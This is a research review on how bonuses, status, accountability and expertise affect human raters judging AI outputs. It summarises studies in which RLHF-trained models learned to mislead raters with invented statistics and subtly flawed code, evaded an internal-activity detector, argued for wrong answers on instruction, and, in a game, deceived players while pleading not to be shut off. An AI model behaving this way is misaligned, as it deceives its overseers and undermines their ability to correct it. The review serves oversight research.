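The scheme could still suit raters who review an AI fact-checker's verdicts, provided the AI's confidence is a good guide to when it will be wrong. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker met that condition fairly well, since it was much more accurate when it was confident. A developer could also close the loophole by hiding the verdict until the rater has recorded an independent label.

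### Giving raters a way to check

Another way to reward accuracy is to let people trade part of their bonus for reliable information. In *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, Buchanan and Hickman (2023) planned an experiment in which 450 people would judge the accuracy of text written by a person or by ChatGPT. Participants could trust the text, distrust it or buy a fact-check. Buchanan explains on the blog Economist Writing Every Day that they earned a bonus for correctly identifying whether a paragraph contained errors. Those who bought a fact-check received a smaller but guaranteed bonus.

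Whether a rater should buy a fact-check depends on how sure they are. Suppose a correct judgement earns $1, a wrong one earns nothing, and a rater who buys a fact-check is guaranteed 70 cents. If raters care only about their average earnings, someone who is 90% sure should decline, because they expect to earn 90 cents without help. Someone who is 55% sure expects only 55 cents and should buy. An ordinary bonus can only encourage the unsure rater to try harder.

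The researchers told some participants whether a person or ChatGPT had written the paragraph and asked others to guess. People who were told bought more fact-checks for both kinds of author. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024), they were no more trusting of human authors, but they were less likely to trust their own judgement of the paragraph. People who had to guess trusted the paragraph more when they believed a person had written it.

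Buchanan thinks naming the author made people consider how the text was produced before they read it. This is plausible, although it is odd that learning the author was human would make readers more cautious. Raters of AI outputs normally know that a machine wrote the text, so they resemble the participants who were told who the author was. They might therefore use a fact-checking service if a developer offered one, even if using it reduced their bonus somewhat.

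Buchanan and Hickman varied what people knew about the author, not whether they could earn a bonus, so their experiment can't show that the bonus improved anyone's judgement. Buying a fact-check also shows caution rather than skill. People who buy one for every paragraph would always be right, but a developer could get the same result by sending every paragraph straight to the fact-checker. Offering fact-checks is worthwhile only if people buy them mainly for the paragraphs they would otherwise misjudge.

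### Weak bonuses, hard tasks and small samples

Beck and colleagues suggest that their bonus failed because the prize was too small or seemed out of reach. This could easily be the explanation, because few people would read a table twice for an average of 7.5 pence, and reviewers may have doubted that they could finish in the top 10%.

Jain and colleagues' bonus was worth much more, but it was hard to earn. Raters typically completed about 14 sentences an hour. If every sentence were equally hard, a rater who was right 67% of the time would reach the required 80% on 14 sentences about one time in nine, and one who was right 75% of the time would reach it a little more than one time in four. That eight-point improvement would add about 17% to the rater's expected pay, which is a real incentive but much smaller than the advertised doubling. In Panizza and colleagues' experiment, one correct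 judgement was enough to double the fee, and accuracy increased by almost seven points.

The bonus was nevertheless large enough to make Jain and colleagues' raters slow down, which suggests that they had not already been working as hard as they could. They had good reason to be diligent without a bonus, because the researchers paid them by the hour, told them why fact-checking matters and urged them to put quality before quantity. A bonus might achieve more with raters on a piece rate, who lose money whenever they stop to check something.

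Beck and colleagues also suspect that their reviewers were already trying hard. Some sent messages saying they found the work motivating, and many spent longer on each table than the researchers had expected. Ho and colleagues' test of whether slower workers do better is inconclusive here. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, but slower reviewers did do better once the researchers controlled for their other characteristics.

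The difficulty of the task can explain some of the results. More care wouldn't have helped a reviewer who didn't understand how BlackBerry calculated its emissions. Difficulty explains less about Jain and colleagues' raters, because they became more accurate when shown evidence and seem to have improved with practice, so the sentences were not too hard for ordinary people to check. The raters may have lacked skill at finding and weighing evidence, which an hour of extra effort wouldn't have given them.

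Statistical power matters more for Jain and colleagues' experiment than for Beck and colleagues'. The unpaid-bonus groups in the same round averaged 72 raters. For unassisted raters, the margin of error runs from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about eight, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit as large as the one Panizza and colleagues found. The researchers would have needed about seven times as many raters to detect a gain of three points reliably.

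A gain of that size might be worth paying for. If one rater in nine earned the bonus, it would add about 11% to the hourly wage bill, although slower work would also raise the cost of each label. Getting five people to judge every sentence would cost five times as much as using one.

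## How well do rewarded judges do when an AI misleads them?

Raters who work for a bonus still approve many false claims when an AI system argues for them persuasively. Researchers have measured how many, using systems that misled people either because they were instructed to or as a side effect of training. In two of the experiments, people earned more for being right, but neither experiment had a comparison group without that incentive, so the results don't show how much the bonus improved accuracy.

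### Answers trained to win approval

Under RLHF, a model can win a rater's approval by being right or by seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested which of these happens. It is an early study of models with about seven billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The researchers never instructed the models to deceive. They counted an answer as misleading if it was wrong and the rater approved it, regardless of what the model represented internally.

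The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own inputs. All the raters earned more for correct judgements than for wrong ones. The researchers had initially hired 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, but dropped ten from each group for faults such as blind agreement with the model, carelessness and cheating.

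For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers, and the other the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two very simple tests, because the raters tended to try only a few simple inputs.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
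|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
| Change in overall approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

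If the share of correct answers stayed constant, the published figures imply that after RLHF raters approved correct answers less often with the task-specific reward and about as often as before in the other two settings. RLHF therefore made raters worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than only making them more willing to approve answers.

Lack of effort can't explain the decline. Raters used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The decline was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters making more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting. A larger bonus would probably have made little difference to raters who were already using all their time.

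Raters might have done better with more time, but Wen and colleagues didn't test a longer limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. The results therefore describe hurried raters, whereas the people who established the correct answers had no time limit.

The raters' comments suggest why the wrong answers became more persuasive. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and raters noticed. After RLHF, the model gave authoritative-looking statistics or picked out real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments were also more consistent, and the remaining flaws in its reasoning were subtler. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other.

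After RLHF, the programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first. Raters relied on running tests instead, which the programs often passed. In one example, a post-RLHF program passed every test its rater devised but only 26.8% of the full test set. The pre-RLHF version passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout let raters find the error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the same two tasks with a reward for being correct. Those models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was to blame. The labels used for the task-specific reward came from people who had no time limit, so even unhurried raters left errors or biases that the model could exploit.

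A detector that examined the models' internal activity did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### Advisers who argue for the wrong answer

A model can mislead people more directly if someone instructs it to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) rewarded 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of these people, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

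For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one, and they called arguing for the wrong one deceptive persuasion. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They were not allowed to search the web.

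| Persuader | Quiz takers followed correct advice | Quiz takers followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was significantly more persuasive than humans both when it gave truthful advice and when it misled people, but its advantage was larger when it misled them. If exactly half of the advice was wrong, quiz takers were right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a human.

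Most of Claude's advantage seems to come from making people more willing to agree. If rejecting advice counts as flagging it, d′ was about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with a human, while c was about 0.55 with Claude and 0.33 with a human. These values partly reflect general knowledge, because quiz takers already knew some answers and could reject wrong advice without noticing anything suspicious about it.

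Quiz takers were more accurate than people who worked alone when Claude argued for the correct answer, and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Both groups could earn the reward, so this comparison shows the effect of having a persuader, not of pay.

Claude became less persuasive during the quiz, but human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that Claude's advice was unreliable. Raters who judge many outputs from one model might learn the same lesson, as long as they find out which outputs were wrong.

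In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether an AI's wrong verdict is more convincing when the AI gives reasons for it. Each of 1,192 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then called each statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were deceptive, meaning they were the opposite of the truth. About half of the participants saw only the verdicts, and the others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT.

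The deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts alone did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons didn't support the verdict, so raters might benefit from checking an explanation's logic. That check won't catch an invented fact that would support the verdict if true.

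Participants earned $10.82 an hour, and Danry and colleagues mention no bonus for accuracy. A bonus might have made some participants more careful. The researchers generated five explanations of each kind for every statement and kept the best. Typical GPT-3 explanations would probably have been less persuasive, but newer models write much better explanations than GPT-3 did.

One of the published examples has the wrong answer. It labels the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although real flight recorders are orange. A single bad item would hardly affect the overall findings, but if it were used as a gold question, it would penalise raters who knew the correct answer.

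### Questioning a deceptive agent

Raters usually judge a finished answer, but *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that lets players question AI agents before judging them. The game ran for three days at an Italian science festival. Each player investigated a fictional incident, such as an offensive email from the festival's own account, with two agents that both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One agent had instructions to tell the truth, while the other had permission to deceive the player about the incident. Both tried to persuade the player not to shut them off. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

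The game kept no score, and players apparently had no reward beyond learning whether they were right. They identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed sessions, or 56.6%. That is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, though a result that good would rarely occur by chance.

Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Asking both agents many of the same questions, as players did in about two-thirds of sessions, made no clear difference either. Players who directly accused an agent were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, although this gap could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that accusing the agent gave it a chance to deny the accusation convincingly.

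The agents' style contained clues that players seem to have missed. The deceptive agent hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful one, and asked the player three times as many questions. A simple statistical program using four such features identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time. Choosing whichever agent wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. But the program was trained on hundreds of sessions in which the deceptive agent was already known, and a festival visitor playing for the first time had no such examples.

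These clues may apply only to GPT-4.1 in these stories. A rater who learned from the game to distrust hedging could do badly elsewhere. Liu and colleagues think Claude was persuasive partly because it expressed more conviction than the human persuaders. Wen and colleagues' model became more misleading as its arguments became more consistent.

### Two advisers instead of one

Wen and colleagues' raters saw only one side of the argument about each passage. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. This is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an opponent is trying to expose them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time.

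*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the debaters and the adviser. The judges were 68 Americans, half of whom held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half of whom were sceptical of those views. For each claim, judges answered once, went through three rounds of argument in which they could question the AI, and then answered again.

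*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and less familiar topics, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each judge chose between two statements before and after one debate or one conversation with an adviser.

| | Debate | One adviser |
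|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | From 63.2% to 70.1% correct (448 sessions) | From 61.4% to 60.0% correct (448 sessions) |
| Carro and colleagues | From 41.3% to 57.6% correct (92 judges) | From 51.3% to 48.8% correct (80 judges) |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who started with the correct answer gave it up about half of the time when a misleading adviser opposed it. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in sessions with one adviser (22.9%). For sceptical judges, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

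The debate judges may also have been better at the task. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 people who had already worked with an adviser, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' initial answers were only slightly more accurate, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but practised and thoughtful people might gain more from any discussion.

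The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because most chatbots are right more than half of the time. The published figures imply that judges were correct in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges treated a better adviser the same way, they would be about as accurate as they were with debate once the adviser was right 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct in about 79% of sessions. Debate is more attractive when the developer doesn't know how much to trust the AI.

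Carro and colleagues' judges improved by more, but they started below chance. Because more of them began wrong than right, even random changes of mind would have raised their accuracy. Random changes probably don't explain the whole gain, since 19 judges switched to the correct answer and only four switched away from it. The debate group finished at 57.6% and the adviser group at 48.8%, but that gap could easily be due to chance in samples this small. Experts hadn't checked the statements either.

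Carro and colleagues also paid the two groups differently, with an average of £16.93 an hour for debates and £11.48 for sessions with one adviser. Some participants also received bonuses, but the researchers don't describe any as a reward for accuracy. Higher hourly pay seems unlikely to explain a gain of 16 percentage points, since many accuracy bonuses have achieved little, but the experiment can't rule out some effect. Rahman and colleagues paid about $16 an hour for their screening survey and apparently offered no bonus for correct judgements.

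Debate has not helped in every experiment. Carro and colleagues describe earlier tests on the collection of passages Wen and colleagues used, in which short debates did not make judges with limited access to the text more accurate. In other tests, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Debate may therefore help most when it gives judges evidence they lack.

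A single adviser also made people overconfident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after a session with one adviser, although their accuracy slipped. After a debate, their confidence rose from 58 to 68, and their accuracy improved too. Rahman and colleagues measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better and always being 50% sure earns 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser, which is worse than if they had always said they were 50% sure.

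Combining judges' answers after a debate helped a little more. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. The majority answer was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

Letting judges talk to one another, as Porter and colleagues recommended for professionals, did not make them more accurate. In a separate experiment with 127 people, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after a subsequent group discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

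## Does status work as well as money?

Developers can also reward accurate raters with status, which costs less than a bonus and can take several forms. Telling raters how well others did on the same task lets them compare themselves but gives nobody a position. A public rank, such as a place on a leaderboard, shows colleagues how a rater compares with them. Selection into a better group, such as a pool of senior reviewers, sets a rater apart and often brings better-paid work. Accountability requires raters to justify a label to somebody, whose opinion of them may depend on the answer. Appeals to the ego did not help people catch liars, though checking facts is a different task.

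### Comparison with other raters

*How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online* (Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues, 2024) compared money with two social messages. Each of 3,999 people in the UK saw one of ten Facebook-style posts about science and rated how valid it was. Half of the posts were valid, and all came from little-known sources. Participants could search the web for as long as they liked. The researchers scored each rating from 1 (least accurate) to 6 (most accurate), so random answers would average 3.5.

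The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The control group saw no message. The second group read that around seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly, followed by the question "What about you?" The third group read that later participants would see their rating and use it to decide. The fourth group could double their fee by judging the post correctly.

| Group | Average score | Gain over control |
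|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.87 | – |
| Told how earlier participants had done | 4.01 | 0.14 |
| Told that their rating would inform others | 3.95 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Fee doubled for a correct answer | 4.22 | 0.35 |

Money worked significantly better than either message. The comparison with earlier participants produced 40% of the gain from money, but the evidence for that gain is thin because its margin of error extends to zero. Ronzani and colleagues don't report a direct test between the two messages, and a difference of 0.06 gives little reason to prefer either.

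Only money made people more likely to check the post in ways that fact-checkers recommend, such as looking up the claim on other sites. The increase was four percentage points, and 85% of the paid group reported using none of these methods. People who used them scored 0.54 higher, but raising the scores of an additional 4% of people by that amount would raise the group's average by only about 0.02. Most of the gain from money must have come from something else, perhaps closer reading.

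The message about earlier participants gave people no rank or reputation, since neither they nor anyone else learned whether they had beaten anyone. It may have worked as a challenge, or as a warning that three people in ten get the answer wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a comparison can help a little, but it doesn't show that status helps.

Telling raters that their labels matter is much the same appeal as the message about informing others. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) describes a similar test in which paid workers marked cells in images. Presenting the work as meaningful improved precision by 3.9% among American workers, which was only marginally significant, and had no effect among Indian workers.

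### Selection into a better group

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offered people both money and entry to an exclusive group. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions about medicine, two branches of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot, but could not search the web. The researchers warned them that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and its answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

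The researchers planned to have an AI imitate each person's way of questioning the chatbot. If this raised the AI's accuracy on other questions by at least ten percentage points, the person would join a pool of "super-contributors", whom the researchers hoped to invite to more exclusive studies. They told a random half of the participants that success would also earn them £6, on top of the £18.16 that everyone received.

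Knowing about the £6 had no significant effect on accuracy or on how much people trusted the chatbot's answer. The offer combined money with status, but both halves of the participants heard about the pool, so the experiment tested only the effect of the money. Testing the effect of status would have required a group that didn't know about the pool.

The experiment was a weak test even of money. The reward depended on whether an AI could learn from a person's method a month or two later, not on whether that person's answers were right. Nobody earned it, although one person's method reached 84.9% accuracy against the required 85%. Each half of the experiment had about 96 people answering four questions each, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five or six percentage points.

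In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues offered much more money. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model that was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The first 67 freelancers earned a flat $17.50 a question. The other 39 could earn a further $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, or up to $675.

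Half of the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions for their research. Freelancers without suggestions were 74% accurate both with and without the bonus. Those with suggestions were 75% accurate with the bonus and 72% without it. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time as the pay and didn't assign the bonus at random, so these figures can't isolate its effect. Freelancers who could earn the bonus still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.

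A select group can produce better labels even if membership motivates no one, because the developer picks better raters for it. Another ten freelancers researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers. Finding raters like these would help a developer more than most bonuses have.

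The scores of these ten people also varied about three times as much as those of the freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answers, probably because people who saw an answer usually followed it, which made good and bad researchers score similarly. Developers who want to identify their best raters should therefore test them without showing them an AI's verdict.

Short tests will promote some raters by luck. If promotion requires at least nine correct answers out of ten, a rater who is normally right 80% of the time has about a 38% chance of passing, and one who is normally right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance. The accuracy of these lucky raters will seem to fall after promotion, even if they work just as hard.

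### Public rank and reviewer tiers

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of rank, badges or reviewer tiers on the accuracy of people paid to rate AI outputs. The closest field experiment involved ordinary crowdwork. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) recruited 300 Mechanical Turk workers and randomly assigned some to a "guild". Members anonymously reviewed one another's work, usually that of people one level below them. Good reviews moved a worker up a level, which brought a public badge and higher recommended pay. Workers outside the guild also reviewed one another, but they never saw the reviews they received, and those reviews had no consequences.

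After two weeks, guild members appeared somewhat more accurate on gold questions, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that rank was responsible, because the guild also offered money and feedback. Most members also had little rank, since 151 of 196 were still at the lowest level.

Whiting and colleagues were more interested in whether reviews could identify good workers. Guild reviewers were stricter, giving an average of 2.5 on a four-point scale compared with 3.0 outside the guild. Their scores also correlated more strongly with workers' accuracy on gold questions (0.36 compared with 0.18). Whiting and colleagues conclude that people review more discerningly when their scores decide somebody's level. This is plausible, but with groups this small, the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance.

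*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) reports conflicting results for leaderboards. Some improved work only at first, because people who joined later saw that the leaders were already far ahead. In one experiment, a leaderboard significantly improved the quality of answers only when workers knew that the top ten would receive a bonus. Accuracy was also lower when the ranking rewarded speed, much as a piece rate does, by counting how many answers workers gave and not only the percentage they got right.

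Other projects attach money to rank from the start. *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation* (2023) describes a contest to label lung ultrasound images in which leaderboard scores determined who could win cash prizes. The scores came from gold questions that looked like all the other images, so contestants had a reason to label every image carefully. Developers could use the same method with AI outputs, but a contest with cash prizes can't show what rank achieves by itself.

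Ranking workers without paying them for their rank may even do harm. In *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, Barankay told some crowdworkers how they ranked on a task where rank had no effect on present or future pay. They were less productive than workers who received no ranking, and less likely to return. The experiment had 330 workers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Ranking Employees*. Ashraf (2021) found that in a sweater factory, private rankings had no average effect on productivity, while public rankings reduced it. Workers who outranked their friends slowed down when colleagues could see the rankings. Raters who work alone at home may feel less of this social pressure.

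*Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* reports the opposite, that ranking improved the performance of students and full-time employees, particularly those more willing to take risks. None of these three experiments measured how well people distinguish true claims from false ones. A developer could measure this by randomly assigning raters to receive a senior title, a raise, both or neither, and comparing their hits and false alarms on gold questions.

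### Accountability

Psychologists have tested accountability more directly, although on a task that differs from labelling. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, asked 71 students to act as judges in two cases of armed robbery. They listened to a report on each case, in which one voice read 27 true statements and another read seven false ones. The false statements made one robber look worse and the other better, and the students knew which voice was reading them.

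Some students learned before listening that they would have to justify their judgements on camera. Others learned this only after listening, and a third group never heard about a camera. All three groups tended to judge the robber more harshly when the false statements made him look worse. The average difference was about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, and telling students they would have to justify their judgements did not significantly reduce it.

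Students who expected the camera from the start also remembered less accurately which statements were true. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their sensitivity was 0.79, compared with 0.91 for students who never heard about the camera. They were not significantly more or less inclined to believe statements, so a change in suspicion doesn't explain their errors. Each group had only 23 or 24 students, so this difference may not replicate.

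Professional judges were no less biased than the students. Pantazi and colleagues gave the same task, without the camera, to 42 judges with almost ten years' experience on average. The judges misremembered 25% of the false statements as true but only 5% of the true ones as false, and the more experienced judges did no better.

The judges also proposed sentences more than a year longer for the robber whom the false statements made look worse. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers excluded 13 of the judges' sentences as outliers, all for the other robber. His remaining sentences averaged only about 14 months, so the excluded ones were almost certainly long, and leaving them out widened the gap.

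Accountability has worked better against other biases. Pantazi and colleagues describe an experiment by Tetlock in which people judged a defendant more harshly if they read the incriminating evidence first. The order did not matter when people knew beforehand that they would have to justify their decision. Accountability may therefore help people weigh evidence more evenly without helping them discard what they know to be false.

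Money did reduce the bias on almost the same task. In *The Achilles' heel of the truth bias?* (2024), Pantazi, Klein and Kissine paid 72 volunteers a basic €5 and offered some of them an extra €5 for each fair sentence they proposed. The false statements made judgements of the two robbers differ by 0.74 points among volunteers offered only the basic payment, but had almost no effect among those offered the bonus.

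In an online experiment with 287 people, the timing of the bonus offer mattered. The gap between the two robbers was 1.14 points without a bonus, 0.47 when people knew about the bonus before listening, and 1.25 when they found out only afterwards. The bonus seems to have made people listen more carefully, which they could no longer do once the reports had finished. Raters can usually reread an output, but developers should still announce a bonus before work begins.

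These results favour money over accountability, but no single experiment compared the two. The prospect of a camera may have made students anxious, whereas the bonus gave people a clear goal. A written explanation might be less distracting than a camera. The task also tested whether people could ignore statements they already knew were false, while a rater has to work out which statements are false.

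### How status could distort labels

If senior raters decide who gets promoted, junior raters have a reason to copy their labels even when they disagree. There is evidence that people follow others' judgements, but not that they do so more when the others are senior. Ronzani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Panizza and others in which earlier users' ratings influenced later users whether those ratings were right or wrong, and even when the later users denied being influenced. Developers can prevent direct copying by hiding senior raters' labels until the junior rater has answered, though junior raters may still learn what their seniors like.

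Raters who want to seem expert may also be reluctant to admit doubt, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Whiting and colleagues noticed that reviewers outside the guild expressed uncertainty, and one added that they could be wrong, while guild reviews were shorter and more direct. The researchers regard the guild's style as more professional, and they didn't measure whether its reviewers were hiding doubts. If raters hid their doubts when labelling, the developer would find it harder to tell which outputs need a second look.

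Finally, raters may flag too much to look skilled. One guild member complained that reviewers were "overly judgmental" because they wanted to show that they deserved their level. Reviewers in the guild did give lower scores than those outside it, but their scores tracked workers' real accuracy at least as well, so the strictness may have been justified. No experiment has shown that status makes raters of AI outputs flag too much. A leaderboard that counted only the falsehoods raters caught would encourage it, and subtracting points for false alarms would remove much of the temptation.

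## Do experts label better than lay raters?

Developers who promote their best raters or hire specialists are paying for expertise, which can mean several things. A pharmacist knows whether a drug dose is right. A detective has years of practice at judging whether people are lying. Someone who uses chatbots all day knows how they write. Any of these might help a rater, but a person can easily have one without the others.

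### Professional lie-catchers

Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which professionals and other people judged the same messages. The professionals included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors, and the others were typically students. Across 20 comparisons, the professionals did worse by 0.025 standard deviations. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the margin of error allows the professionals an advantage of at most about 0.05 standard deviations.

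When all the studies are pooled, including those that tested only one group, professionals were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for everyone else. But the groups often judged different messages, and the gap shrank to half a percentage point once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences such as whether judges could hear the speaker. Professionals also called fewer messages true, 52% compared with 56%. Their work may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling who is lying.

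A group's average accuracy doesn't rule out a few gifted people within it. In *The wizards of deception detection* (2004), O'Sullivan and Ekman claimed to have found 29 such "wizards" by screening more than 12,000 people. Bond and Uysal objected in *On lie detection "wizards"* (2007) that when so many people take short tests, luck alone will produce some very high scores. O'Sullivan replied that the critics had misdescribed the selection procedure and ignored one class of wizards.

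Luck could produce 29 wizards if the researchers required only one further high score after the first test, but probably not if they required two. Suppose 12,000 people who are each right 54% of the time take a test of ten items. About 240 will get at least nine right by luck. If those 240 take two more such tests, about 40 will score eight or more on exactly one of them, and about two will do so on both.

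Bond and DePaulo were already sceptical of high scores in general. They note that accuracy of about 70% appears only on tests with few messages and only among some of the people tested, and they think random variation is the most likely explanation. A better test of the wizards would have them judge many new lies, because lucky scores wouldn't last.

Training may improve raters' accuracy only on the kinds of lies they practice on. In *Producing deception detection expertise* (2015), 19 graduate students watched six sets of videos over eight weeks. They judged whether the person in each video was telling the truth and then learned the answer. In the first five sets, people said whether they had cheated on an exam, and the students' accuracy rose from about 69% to about 89%. In the sixth set, people said whether they had committed a staged robbery, and accuracy dropped to 46%.

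The students had apparently learned something about the exam videos that didn't help them with the robbery videos. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few students and no untrained group to show whether the later exam videos were easier. But if the students had become much better at catching liars in general, they should have scored above chance on the robbery videos.

The same could happen to raters who practise on gold questions. A developer can check for this by leaving one kind of error out of the training and then testing raters on it.

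### Questions that a web search can't answer

Knowledge of the subject makes a much larger difference than experience with liars. One clear demonstration is GPQA (2023), a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote the questions so that people couldn't easily find the answers online. Other specialists, who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified later. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

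Both groups could earn bonuses for correct answers, so a lack of incentive probably doesn't explain the outsiders' low scores. There was no group without a bonus, so the results don't show how much the money helped. But even with the bonuses, the outsiders scored only nine percentage points above guessing after half an hour of searching.

Specialists add less to ordinary rating than results on these questions suggest, because the question writers designed them to stump non-specialists. Many claims in a chatbot's answers are much easier to look up. In Jain and colleagues' study, crowdworkers were correct about two-thirds of the time even on sentences that were hard for the AI fact-checker.

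AI models have since caught up with the specialists. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the 198 hardest questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the test was new. OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The specialists' 65% isn't directly comparable because it comes from the full test. Diamond includes only questions that both of the specialists who checked them answered correctly, so their score on it is automatically 100%. Specialists who hadn't seen the questions would do worse, and most would probably score below 96%.

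A specialist's label may be much less useful when the model knows more than the specialist. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-choice questions and gets 960 right. A specialist who is right 74% of the time answers the same questions independently and flags every model answer that differs from their own. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the specialist will flag about 37 of the 40 wrong answers but also about 250 of the right ones, so only about one flag in eight will be justified.

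A developer could still use these flags to choose which answers to recheck, since the flagged answers would include nearly all of the model's mistakes. Checking 287 answers is much less work than checking 1,000. But the developer shouldn't train the model on the specialist's labels as they stand, because this would penalise 250 correct answers. The developer also shouldn't pay a bonus for disagreeing with the model.

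The specialist might do better by reading the model's reasoning and looking for a faulty step, which can be easier than solving the problem from scratch. But a persuasive argument may mislead a specialist who would have got the answer right alone. Specialists also supplied the answers used to grade the model, which scored 96%. Someone who writes a question about their own research has an advantage over a colleague seeing it for the first time, so the most valuable expert label may come from the person who wrote the question.

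### The same AI answers, judged by experts and lay people

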